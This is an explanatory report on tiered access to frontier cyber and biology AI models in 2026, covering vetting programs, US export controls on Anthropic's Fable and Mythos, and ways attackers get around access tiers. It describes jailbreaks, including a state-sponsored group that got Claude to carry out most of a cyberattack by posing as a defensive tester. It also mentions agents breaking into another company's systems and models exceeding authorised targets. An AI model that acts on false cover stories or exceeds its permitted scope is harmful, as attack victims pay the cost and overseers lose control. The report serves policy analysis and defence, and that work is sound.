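Blue made so little difference because it removed only the filters around the model, and OpenAI had also trained the model to refuse such requests. OpenAI had to train another model to serve Red customers, whereas Anthropic can turn Fable into Mythos by switching off classifiers. The test deliberately used requests that ordinary models refuse, so it doesn't show that Blue was useless for everyday defense.

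OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber on November 5, at first only to selected Red customers. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6 Cyber outperforms the company's general-purpose GPT-6 Astra model on most security tasks. OpenAI's researchers used it to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in Firefox and to write working exploits for 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system. Approval, which in May had mainly meant fewer refusals, could by November also give customers a more capable model.

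Blue had meanwhile become less useful for people who wanted the newest models. By late November, according to OpenAI, it still reduced refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but users of GPT-6.2 Astra needed Red. Individuals could not apply for Red, though in August OpenAI had described both tiers as available to approved individuals. On GPT-6 Astra, a Blue user got fewer refusals only if their organization had Red approval, so a freelancer and a bank employee who passed the same identity check could get different help from the same model.

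### How OpenAI checks applicants

An individual who applies for Daybreak Blue has to be at least 18 and go through these steps, which OpenAI describes in its instructions:

1. Get an eligible paid plan.
2. Turn on stricter account security, with at least two secure sign-in methods. One must be a physical security key, a small device that proves the owner is signing in.
3. Pass an identity check.
4. Choose the physical key to use for Daybreak, and wait for OpenAI's decision.

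A physical key protects against a thief who tricks an approved user into giving away a password. In May OpenAI required phishing-resistant sign-in only from individuals who used its most permissive models. It later extended the requirement to everyone with individual access and made a physical key compulsory, giving existing users until October 1.

Organizations apply through a separate form, and the person who submits it must prove their identity and provide basic details about the business. Under the attached terms, the organization promises that its answers are true and that only its own staff will use the access. If someone misuses the organization's credentials and a third party claims damages, the organization must cover OpenAI's costs, without the usual limits on liability. OpenAI can suspend access at its sole discretion. Government agencies have their own version of the program,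 which they may not use for offensive operations.

The checks are less useful if OpenAI can't see what users do after approval. Some business customers have zero data retention, so OpenAI does not keep their requests. Others reach the models through another company's platform, where OpenAI may know less about the user and the purpose of a request. In April the company warned that it might limit access to its permissive models in both cases.

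OpenAI has since found ways to serve some of these customers. Amazon's cloud service offers GPT-5.6 versions of Blue and Red. An organization with zero data retention can use GPT-6 Cyber if it sets up what OpenAI calls Private Safety Processing and sends its requests from internet addresses on an approved list.

Customers are not allowed to pass their access on to their own clients, but OpenAI made an exception for security companies in June. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reports that companies in a new partner program could build GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access into products they sold. This could benefit small businesses that would never apply for access themselves, but OpenAI then depends on the security companies to know who their customers are.

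### GPT-Rosalind

On April 16 OpenAI announced GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug research named after the chemist Rosalind Franklin. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) reports that the model outperformed GPT-5.4 on 6 of 11 tasks in LABBench2, a test of research skills. The largest gain was in designing the materials for copying pieces of DNA.

OpenAI also tested GPT-Rosalind with Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company, on unpublished RNA sequences. The best of the model's ten submissions ranked above the 95th percentile of human experts at predicting what a sequence does, and around the 84th percentile at designing new sequences. A single submission would probably rank lower.

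OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* compares a later version with GPT-5.5 on three of the company's own tests:

| Test | GPT-Rosalind | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicinal chemistry | 27.5% | 25.1% |
| Genomics and quantitative biology | 21.6% | 20.4% |
| Help with laboratory procedures | 63.2% | 55.8% |

Only the laboratory test shows a large gain. On the other two tests, a researcher without approval would have lost little by using GPT-5.5, as long as its safeguards didn't block the answer. OpenAI also gave everyone a free plugin that connects its ordinary models to more than 50 scientific databases and tools.

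At launch, only business customers in the United States could apply for the model. They had to do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and restrict access to approved staff. OpenAI opened the program to eligible organizations worldwide on September 11.

OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two tiers within the program. Discovery covers everyday work such as analyzing data and planning experiments, with stricter monitoring. Research covers more advanced biology and includes GPT-6 Rosalind Research, which only a limited set of organizations can use. Laboratories at American universities can apply separately through the scientist in charge. Foreign universities have to apply as organizations, and people working alone cannot apply.

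There are reasons this is stricter than the cyber program. The owner of a computer system can authorize an attack on it, and OpenAI's cyber terms rely on such permission, but nobody can authorize research into a more dangerous virus on behalf of everyone it might infect. A software company can also often fix a flaw within weeks of learning about it, while developing and distributing a vaccine usually takes much longer.

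Institutions also matter more in biology than in cybersecurity. Many security researchers work alone with a laptop, but most experimental biologists need a laboratory, where colleagues and safety staff may notice suspicious work. Checking a biologist's institution is therefore probably more informative than checking their passport. But the argument is weaker for people who study biological data on a computer, and OpenAI considers them among the users who benefit most from GPT-Rosalind.

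### What an identity check can establish

A successful identity check connects an account to a real person. OpenAI can then ban that person rather than only an email address, and it can identify them if investigators trace an attack to the account. This should deter people who would misuse the model only if they could stay anonymous.

Verifying a person's identity doesn't establish what they intend. A security professional with a genuine passport and a respectable employer may still attack a former client. Professional references and a description of the planned work provide more evidence, but a dishonest applicant can supply both. OpenAI says in the application form that it doesn't expect these measures to prevent all misuse, so it keeps monitoring users and blocking some requests after approval.

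Permission is also harder to verify than identity. A consultant may have a contract to test one of a company's servers but not another, and OpenAI normally has to rely on the consultant's account of what the contract covers. The model might also go beyond the authorized target by itself. OpenAI lists both misuse and misalignment, meaning that a model pursues something its user didn't intend, as risks of reduced safeguards. It advises customers to isolate the models from sensitive systems. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* says that the company trained the newest model to stay within the limits researchers set.

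### The burden on independent researchers

Independent researchers have to pay for a plan and set up a physical key before they can start the identity check, according to OpenAI's troubleshooting advice. They bear these costs even if OpenAI rejects them. The expense is trivial for a large company but may matter to a student or a volunteer in a low-wage country, where suitable keys may also be harder to buy.

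In August OpenAI told people who failed the identity check that they could not retry or appeal, and that its support staff could not explain or change the result. Anthropic, by comparison, lets rejected applicants to its cyber program reapply after seven days.

Users described such problems on OpenAI's forum. In *Issue with ID/Passport Verification for TAC*, one person reported many failed attempts to photograph a South Korean identity card, and another had trouble verifying from Saudi Arabia, a supported country. In *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, a user found that OpenAI's system listed their account as eligible but their verification as failed. These complaints suggest that an honest applicant's result can depend on how well the software handles their documents. They don't show how often checks fail, and neither South Korea nor Saudi Arabia is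 poor.

Approved users could also lose access through no fault of their own, even if they had built their work around the model. In August OpenAI removed Blue access from some individuals after correcting an error in its verification process, and asked them to apply again. One user wrote in *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026) that they had used Blue for more than a month, lost it because of this error, and then failed the new check.

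In September OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidized access, training and support for people who protect essential services in the United States and abroad (*Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*). The money may help a small water company, but a freelancer who looks for flaws in widely used software doesn't obviously qualify.

### Vetting or refusing everyone

Despite these problems, vetting is probably better for cybersecurity than refusing everyone. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were getting high refusal rates from the leading models. Criminals can switch to less restricted models without telling anyone, while a hospital or bank may be limited to suppliers it has approved. If every leading company refused security requests, mainly people who follow rules would go without help.

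Suppose that 10,000 people want help writing exploits and 100 of them are malicious. If the checks stop 95 of the malicious people but reject a fifth of the honest ones, 7,920 honest people and 5 malicious ones get access. Refusing everyone would stop those five, but it would also deny help to all 9,900 honest people. The numbers are invented, and the better choice depends on how much damage five approved attackers could do. In biology, even one might be too many, which supports GPT-Rosalind's stricter rules.

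OpenAI argued for wide access in April, writing that it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* added in October that defenders had only a limited time to prepare before advanced attack capabilities became widely available. The company also has a commercial interest in this argument. Shao reports that it considers security tools an important way to increase sales to businesses.

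OpenAI still decides centrally who gets access, even if software does part of the checking. Clear criteria make those decisions less arbitrary, but applicants who can't learn why they were rejected can't tell whether OpenAI followed the criteria. Giving reasons for rejections and having a person review disputed cases would help honest applicants, though detailed reasons could also help dishonest applicants prepare a better application.

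## The US government decides who may use a model: June and July 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic wrote the rules for their own access programs, but in June 2026 the US government began making some of those decisions. On June 2 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invited developers to let the government examine their strongest models before release. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export law to bar foreigners from two models that Anthropic had already released.

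### The executive order of June 2

The order introduced the term "covered frontier model" for a model whose cyber abilities pass a classified threshold, regardless of its skill in biology. Under *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the NSA decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. The test is also classified, and officials share results with developers "as appropriate".

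Officials had 60 days to design a voluntary framework with AI companies. Under it, a developer would be able to:

- ask the government whether a model in development qualifies
- give the government access to a qualifying model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it
- choose those trusted partners together with the government

The 30 days come before the release to partners, so the public could wait longer than a month. BGR, a Washington lobbying firm, reports in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) that a draft from May had allowed the government 90 days and that some industry officials had asked for 14.

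The order also directed officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. These organizations had little chance of joining Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which favored partners whose software or services reached millions of people.

One clause states that nothing in the section on frontier models authorizes officials to require a license or other permission to release a model. But the clause limits only what officials can do under that section. Another clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, including export laws.

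The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that a voluntary scheme could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part or if the review was too short to find the risks. It also warned that attackers might target the sensitive model details that the government would collect.

### The directive of June 12

Anthropic had told the government several times about the June 9 launch of Fable 5, and nobody had objected, a source close to the company said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were both offline by the night of Friday, June 12:

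| Date and Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| June 11 | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, tells Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about a jailbreak of Fable 5 |
| June 12, early | Officials spend hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, by one official's account |
| June 12, 1 p.m. | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, by an Anthropic source's account |
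| June 12, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the export directive |
| June 12, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access |

The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. A source familiar with the company told Herrera and Nolan (*The week that changed AI*, 2026) that the government had given no earlier sign that it considered the export of Fable a national security threat.

The directive, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required Anthropic to get government approval before making either model available to anyone abroad, or to any foreign national anywhere, including its own employees. Lutnick warned of civil and criminal penalties. The directive did not affect Anthropic's other models.

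Under US export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Giving a German engineer in San Francisco access to the models was therefore an export to Germany, and blocking foreign internet addresses would not have prevented it. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

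Anthropic was already keeping its models from foreign adversaries, according to Axios. The people who newly lost access were therefore mostly Americans and citizens of friendly countries.

### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells a company that it needs a license for a particular export. The department has used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security. It had never before used export controls to limit the release of a leading AI model.

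Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds that the rules fit the directive poorly. One regulation that Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence work by users from listed countries, including Russia and China, yet his letter applied to foreigners from every country. A deemed export must also be a "release" of technology or source code, but Fable's users receive only answers and never see the model's parameters. The department had earlier classified cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

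The government could answer that access eventually gives away the technology because foreigners can copy a model through distillation, as Anthropic itself has often warned. The Harvard essay compares distillation to reconstructing source code from a ready-to-run program. A skilled person can do that with a lot of work, but the deemed-export rule still excludes ready-to-run programs.

Other lawyers disagreed about how strong the government's position was. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) called the legal authority plausible but thought the facts were still unclear. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground", partly because courts had treated published computer code as protected speech.

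On June 23, Legion Legaltech sued the government, arguing among other things that using a model through the cloud is not a release of its technology. The government lifted the controls a week later, which left the courts little time to decide the case.

### The Amazon report

Amazon's researchers had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon told Anthropic, and Jassy then mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Bessent, who was leading the government's response to Mythos because of the danger cyberattacks posed to the financial system.

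Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber abilities of every company's leading models. It is unclear whether he expected the government to act against Anthropic, in which Amazon had invested at least $13 billion. Axios reported that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

Anthropic then tested whether weaker models could do what Fable had done in the report. Many of them, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could also write the report's one exploit demonstration. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) had already described the flaws as minor and previously known.

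Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it got some outside support from Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security. She read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with their findings.

The Kimi K2.7 result matters most for an export control because foreigners who lost access to Fable could download Kimi, which found the same flaws. Neither Anthropic nor the US government could switch Kimi off. Software companies made a similar argument about foreign encryption products in the 1990s. But the argument applies only to the abilities described in the Amazon report. Kimi would not have been a substitute if the bypass had exposed abilities that weaker models lacked.

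### The South Korean partner

Project Glasswing had already damaged the government's trust in Anthropic. Officials had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organizations it wanted to admit, many of them abroad. The company later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan summarize.

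Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier* reports that Wired identified the company as SK Telecom, South Korea's largest wireless carrier. SK Telecom denied any link with China. The government had asked Anthropic to cut off SK Telecom's access, and Anthropic quickly did so, days before the directive.

Lutnick's letter did not mention the carrier, according to Slashdot's *The Korean Telecom Giant At the Center of Anthropic's Mythos Controversy*. But the Post reported that the NSA had been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. The Amazon report may therefore have prompted a step that some officials already wanted. That would also help explain why they chose a ban on foreigners, which makes more sense as a response to an untrusted foreign partner than to a jailbreak that an American criminal could use just as well.

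### The government's reasons

An administration official told Axios that the government did not regard other models as national security threats, because none surpassed the level Mythos had set. Officials wanted to make sure the government's own defenses were strong enough before anyone released a model at or above that level. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained of a "lack of seriousness" at Anthropic, which had dismissed the jailbreak as isolated instead of fixing it or pausing access.

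Anthropic itself had warned about weak safeguards, most recently a week before the launch, so officials had some reason to worry. An official who heard about a bypass two days after the launch could not immediately know whether it was harmless, and a pause can be reversed, unlike a cyberattack.

This is a good argument for a short pause, but a weaker defense of how the government imposed it. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of the jailbreak, and Lutnick gave no details of the national security concern in his letter. The suspension also lasted more than two weeks, although Anthropic had argued from the first evening that other public models could find the same flaws.

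Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in law that was transparent and based on technical facts. It warned that if one narrow jailbreak were grounds for recalling any model, nearly all new releases in the industry would stop. The administration was in a separate dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models, which made it harder for outsiders to judge how much of the decision was about security.

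### The return in stages

Senior technical staff from Anthropic had arrived in Washington by June 14, but the talks reached an impasse two days later. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many AI security experts consider impossible at present. Anthropic's models then returned in three stages:

1. On June 26 the government approved access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organizations.
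2. On June 30 it lifted the export controls on both models.
3. On July 1 Fable 5 became available again worldwide through Anthropic's own services. Other companies' cloud services were to follow.

The model with fewer safeguards became available again first, because the government could approve its users one organization at a time. After the controls ended, Anthropic was still coordinating with officials on when its other Glasswing partners, including foreign ones, could use Mythos 5. The government therefore kept some influence over the privileged tier without a formal order.

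Before Fable returned, Anthropic trained another safeguard classifier, which blocked the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. This fell far short of making the model impossible to jailbreak. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic said they agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. It may have added little security, because flagged requests went to Opus 4.8, one of the models that had found the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's tests. Unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards blocked the request, a user could get much the same help from it.

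### A scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic and the government had argued over how serious the jailbreak was without any agreed way to measure it. Anthropic therefore began drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Its proposal scores each jailbreak on four criteria:

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools, including weaker models, can do the same | The jailbreak significantly speeds up even experts |
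| Breadth | It helps only with narrow targets | One technique works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it requires specialist knowledge | It is widely known and available online |

The Amazon technique would score low for capability gain, based on Anthropic's evidence, but it might score higher for ease of weaponization because company officials had called it relatively simple. The June proposal included no method for combining the four scores, so two people could agree on every score and still disagree about whether to withdraw a model.

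Anthropic promised to begin countermeasures against the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers were using to cripple power grids or banks, as soon as it confirmed their severity. It also set up a program for researchers to report jailbreaks and planned a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock.

Anthropic made broader commitments to the government at the same time. It promised to give officials early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and to provide staff to help officials run tests. It would quickly report significant jailbreaks, share the safeguards it built in response, and show officials its reports on attackers before publication. It also offered computing power and dedicated teams for joint research, and promised to work toward a voluntary industry-wide standard.

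Anthropic's first commitment goes further than the order by including access to the models' safeguards as well as the models. The Amazon dispute had been about safeguards, and testing only the unrestricted model would not have shown an official how well Fable's classifiers worked.

### GPT-5.6

On June 26, the day the government approved the first users of Mythos 5, OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models but did not release them to the public. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) explained that the government had asked the company to start with a small group of trusted partners. OpenAI told the government who these partners were, but its announcement did not give their names or number.

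Sol, the strongest of the three models, was competitive with Mythos Preview on a test of writing exploits, while producing about a third as much text. That put it close to the level that worried officials, though OpenAI said Sol did not cross its threshold for critical cyber risk. During the preview, OpenAI also held back Terra, a model for everyday work, and Luna, the cheapest of the three.

OpenAI complied but objected to making this a lasting practice, because it kept the best tools from cyber defenders, among others. It said it had agreed to a short delay because that was the best way to reach a broad release within weeks. The voluntary framework did not exist yet and OpenAI had received no export directive, so the government decided who could use the models first just by making a request.

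Sol became public on Thursday, July 9, after a 13-day restricted preview. Axios' *GPT-5.6 buzz builds with launch imminent* (2026) gave that date the day before, and the software company Box lists it as the release date. *OpenAI launches GPT-5.6 models with new coding push* (Tarre, 2026), dated July 10, describes all three models as already generally available.

### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the voluntary framework at the beginning of August. On August 4, White House staff reviewed it with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, but did not plan to publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) points out that the order classifies the test and the threshold, but not the framework itself.

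Outsiders know about the framework mainly from people briefed on the meetings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a covered model must be closed, meaning that its parameters are not public. It must also have state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks, but the framework does not clearly define either condition. Officials from several parts of the government would review the model for 30 days. During that time, the company would keep the model in a high-security environment, log who uses it and limit its own employees' access.

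The limit on employees is unusual because it would restrict even the developer's own access. Nolan (2026) notes in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that many earlier AI regulation proposals had overlooked companies' use of their own unreleased models. OpenAI's agents had recently broken into another company's systems, partly with the help of an unreleased model.

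The framework excludes open-weight models and does not restrict them after release. These include the Chinese models that most concern the US government, which a voluntary American review would hardly have reached anyway. The exclusion is harder to justify for American developers. The government could take Fable away from its users within hours, but nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded, so review before release matters more for open models than for closed ones.

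Companies that were not at the meeting did not know whether the framework applied to them, and some open-weight developers feared that customers would prefer models with government approval. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group, argued that a rulebook for protecting the public doesn't work if only technology companies know the rules. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, wanted to give oversight of AI to a civilian agency whose decisions people could see and question.

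Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that by September a coalition of groups from the left and right was asking the White House to publish the framework. The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

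The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. No law requires a company to join, and the order rules out using the framework as a license. But a developer that declines knows the Commerce Department already shut down one company's best models with a letter in June, which probably makes participation much less voluntary than the order suggests.

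### China's draft controls

On October 16 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. The draft would restrict the overseas deployment of listed models but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases, and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. China's commerce ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

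Under these rules, a foreigner could use a restricted Chinese model on a server in China, while the company would need a license to install the same model abroad. Lutnick's directive barred foreigners from using Fable even though the model never left Anthropic's control. The Chinese draft is closer to the older idea of an export as handing over the technology itself, and it would not require companies to check the nationality of their websites' users.

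The draft offers less protection against misuse through a hosted service, because a foreign attacker could still send requests to a restricted model and the provider would have to stop them with its own safeguards. But the draft's scope was public before the final rules took effect, whereas Anthropic learned of the American restriction from a letter that took effect immediately. In the meantime, Chinese companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

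## Do access tiers reduce misuse?

A tier reduces misuse only while the people it excludes cannot get the same capability some other way. In the 1990s, people without access to strong encryption products could download PGP, which was as strong as the encryption that approved banks later received. People who want more help than an AI model's public tier gives can try to get past the safeguards, use someone else's account, train a copy on the model's answers, or switch to another developer's model. So far, none of these methods gives an attacker the newest model's full ability as easily as PGP gave people strong encryption. A tier can therefore give defenders some time, and its value depends largely on how they use it.

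### Getting past the safeguards

In November 2025 Anthropic announced that it had disrupted a cyberattack in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude against about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The group got past Claude's safeguards by posing as a security firm doing defensive tests, according to *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss. Claude then carried out 80 to 90% of the operation without human help.

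This case is a good argument for vetting. The attackers made their false claim to the model, which could not check it. Anthropic and OpenAI now ask for evidence for the same kind of claim before they lift safeguards. A state could forge that evidence, but doing so would take more work than typing a cover story.

Anthropic banned 832 accounts for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, according to *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. About two-thirds had used AI to make offensive tools such as malware. The count leaves out any attackers Anthropic missed, and the period ended before Fable and its stricter safeguards came out.

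*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of simple bypass techniques on several models. They worked 64% to 100% of the time on GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, and never on Claude models with safeguards. The researchers published the study through Anthropic, which had an interest in the comparison. Because the tests used simple techniques, they can't show how Claude would hold up against a skilled attacker with months to work. But they suggest that a casual attacker would find it easier to switch models than to break Claude's safeguards.

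The closest counterpart to a jailbreak in the history of export-grade encryption is Fortify, the browser add-on, which Netscape could not remove from its users' computers. A jailbreak, by contrast, has to work on the provider's servers every time, and the provider can block it for everyone at once, as Anthropic did with most uses of the technique in the Amazon report.

### Resold and falsely obtained accounts

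On November 24, 2026, officials at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wrote that they had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were using software designed for authorized test attacks, together with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", as CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports. Such resellers sell access to a company's models without its permission.

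The passages CyberScoop quotes don't identify the resold models or give the share of attacks that used them. A buyer might get only an ordinary public account with its safeguards, so the warning is not evidence that anyone is selling access to Mythos or to OpenAI's Daybreak Red. The clearest known leak from a privileged tier is still the reported use of Mythos Preview by a group that got access through a contractor.

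Reselling accounts weakens bans and identity checks, even if the safeguards stay on. The provider knows who opened the account but not who is using it. If it closes the account, the buyer can get another.

The risk also grows with the number of people a provider approves. If each approved user had a 1 in 1,000 chance per year (an invented rate) of selling, lending or losing their access, a program with 200 users would have an 18% chance of at least one leak in a year, while one with 10,000 users would average about ten leaks a year. Physical security keys and limits on the number of users make most sense as ways to keep such leaks rare.

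Unlike a leaked copy of PGP, a borrowed AI account stops working once the provider notices the misuse and closes the account. But that may take a while, and an attacker can do a lot of damage before then.

### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation resembles the way Eric Young built SSLeay from Netscape's public documentation. Netscape had to describe its protocol so that other companies' software could use it, just as an AI company has to show customers its model's answers.

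A copy made this way should be weakest at whatever the public tier blocks. If Fable never writes exploits for ordinary users, its answers contain none for a copy to learn from. In July 2026, British and American government researchers tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. The test measured whether a model could turn a given flaw into a complete exploit, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 did better than the open-weight GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin.

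The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises distillation as a possible explanation for the gap. The gap would fit a model trained partly on restricted answers, but it would also fit a developer with less computing power or less interest in security, so it is weak evidence that blocking answers slows the copying of dangerous skills. If blocking does slow copying, the answers that approved users receive are more useful to a copier than the public ones, and a resold Mythos account would be more serious than any single attack made with it.

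### Open-weight models

Open-weight models are the largest way around access tiers. An attacker who downloads one doesn't need to deceive a provider, and no provider can monitor what they do with it.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones, whose developers keep the parameters private. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared the two on 70 short security tasks and on longer simulated attacks against whole networks. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks and one from nearly seven months earlier on the long attacks. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. AISI considered the long attacks a less reliable measure because it had fewer of them.

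The research group Epoch AI got a similar result for GLM-5.3. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, places it level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported this estimate on October 23 and counted back from that date, so GLM-5.3 was probably only four or five months behind when it came out in August.

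*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) shows how much the starting date matters. When Moonshot published the parameters of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on November 4, the model was 64 days behind on a general index of AI ability. By December 3 it was 93 days behind, although no closed model released in between affected that figure. The lag grows by one day every day until a better open-weight model appears.

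AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes tests of the two models on three new simulated networks. In these tests, Kimi K3.1 Pro became the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5 on security tasks, though neither model completed the hardest network. Moonshot published Kimi's parameters about five months after Mythos 5 came out in June.

| Estimate | Open-weight model | Distance behind closed models |
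|---|---|---|
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months on security tasks |
| Barry, October | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months on security tasks |
| AISI, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months on simulated attacks |
| Raschka, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 3 months on general ability |

Glasswing's head start was at the short end of this range. Anthropic gave partners Mythos Preview in April, and Fasano and colleagues count GLM-5.3, released four months later, among similarly capable models. By its own count, Zhipu used GLM-5.3 to find 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, and it rated 1,097 of them medium or high severity. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) notes that the model did worse than Western ones on some other security tests. Still, by August it was possible to find vulnerabilities in bulk without being granted access by Anthropic.

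An attacker who settles for the abilities of older models also saves money. At the developers' advertised prices, each attempt at AISI's long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker Chinese model.

Foreign encryption products weakened the American export controls in much the same way, but with no delay, because a 128-bit cipher from Switzerland protected a message as well as one from California. An attacker who switches to an open-weight model today gets one that is a few months behind the frontier. The availability of alternatives is therefore a weaker argument against restricting access to the newest abilities than it was against export controls, but it is just as strong against restricting access to older ones.

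### What the recent attacks needed

Many of the attacks reported this autumn needed only abilities that older models already had. Eric Loui, an analyst at the security firm CrowdStrike, told a conference in November that the firm was tracking dozens of groups that increasingly left decisions to AI. Some used older open models, such as DeepSeek's, inside software that guides the model through an attack. One group gave a model only basic instructions to break into a healthcare organization in Argentina, and within 90 minutes the model had found and exploited a flaw.

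The NCSC officials wrote that the attackers were exploiting known weaknesses, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the officials had seen. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that they also wrote that the tools gave "no new capability" to a typical attacker. The attacks had become faster, cheaper and more persistent.

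Withholding the best model from the public could therefore have prevented few of these attacks. We also can't tell from the rise whether tiers work for the more dangerous abilities they are meant to restrict, because attackers had little need of those. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that in September software makers were issuing patches at record rates and nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. The NCSC later dated the rise to that month, soon after GLM-5.3 came out. The timing suggests that GLM-5.3 may have contributed, but the NCSC's account points to cheap automation in general rather than to any one model.

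### Giving defenders a head start

In 2025 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, argued for "differential access", which means giving defenders new capabilities before attackers can get them. The institute accepted that restrictions will eventually leak. But a few months of exclusive use can have a lasting benefit, because once a user installs a fix, no attacker can use that flaw against them, even with a better model later. AISI similarly calls the gap between closed and open models "preparation time" for defenders.

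American intelligence officials also defended the export controls as a delay. The delay itself benefited them, because each year of weak encryption let them read messages for another year. Delaying the spread of hacking ability, by contrast, has little lasting value unless defenders use the time to fix vulnerabilities.

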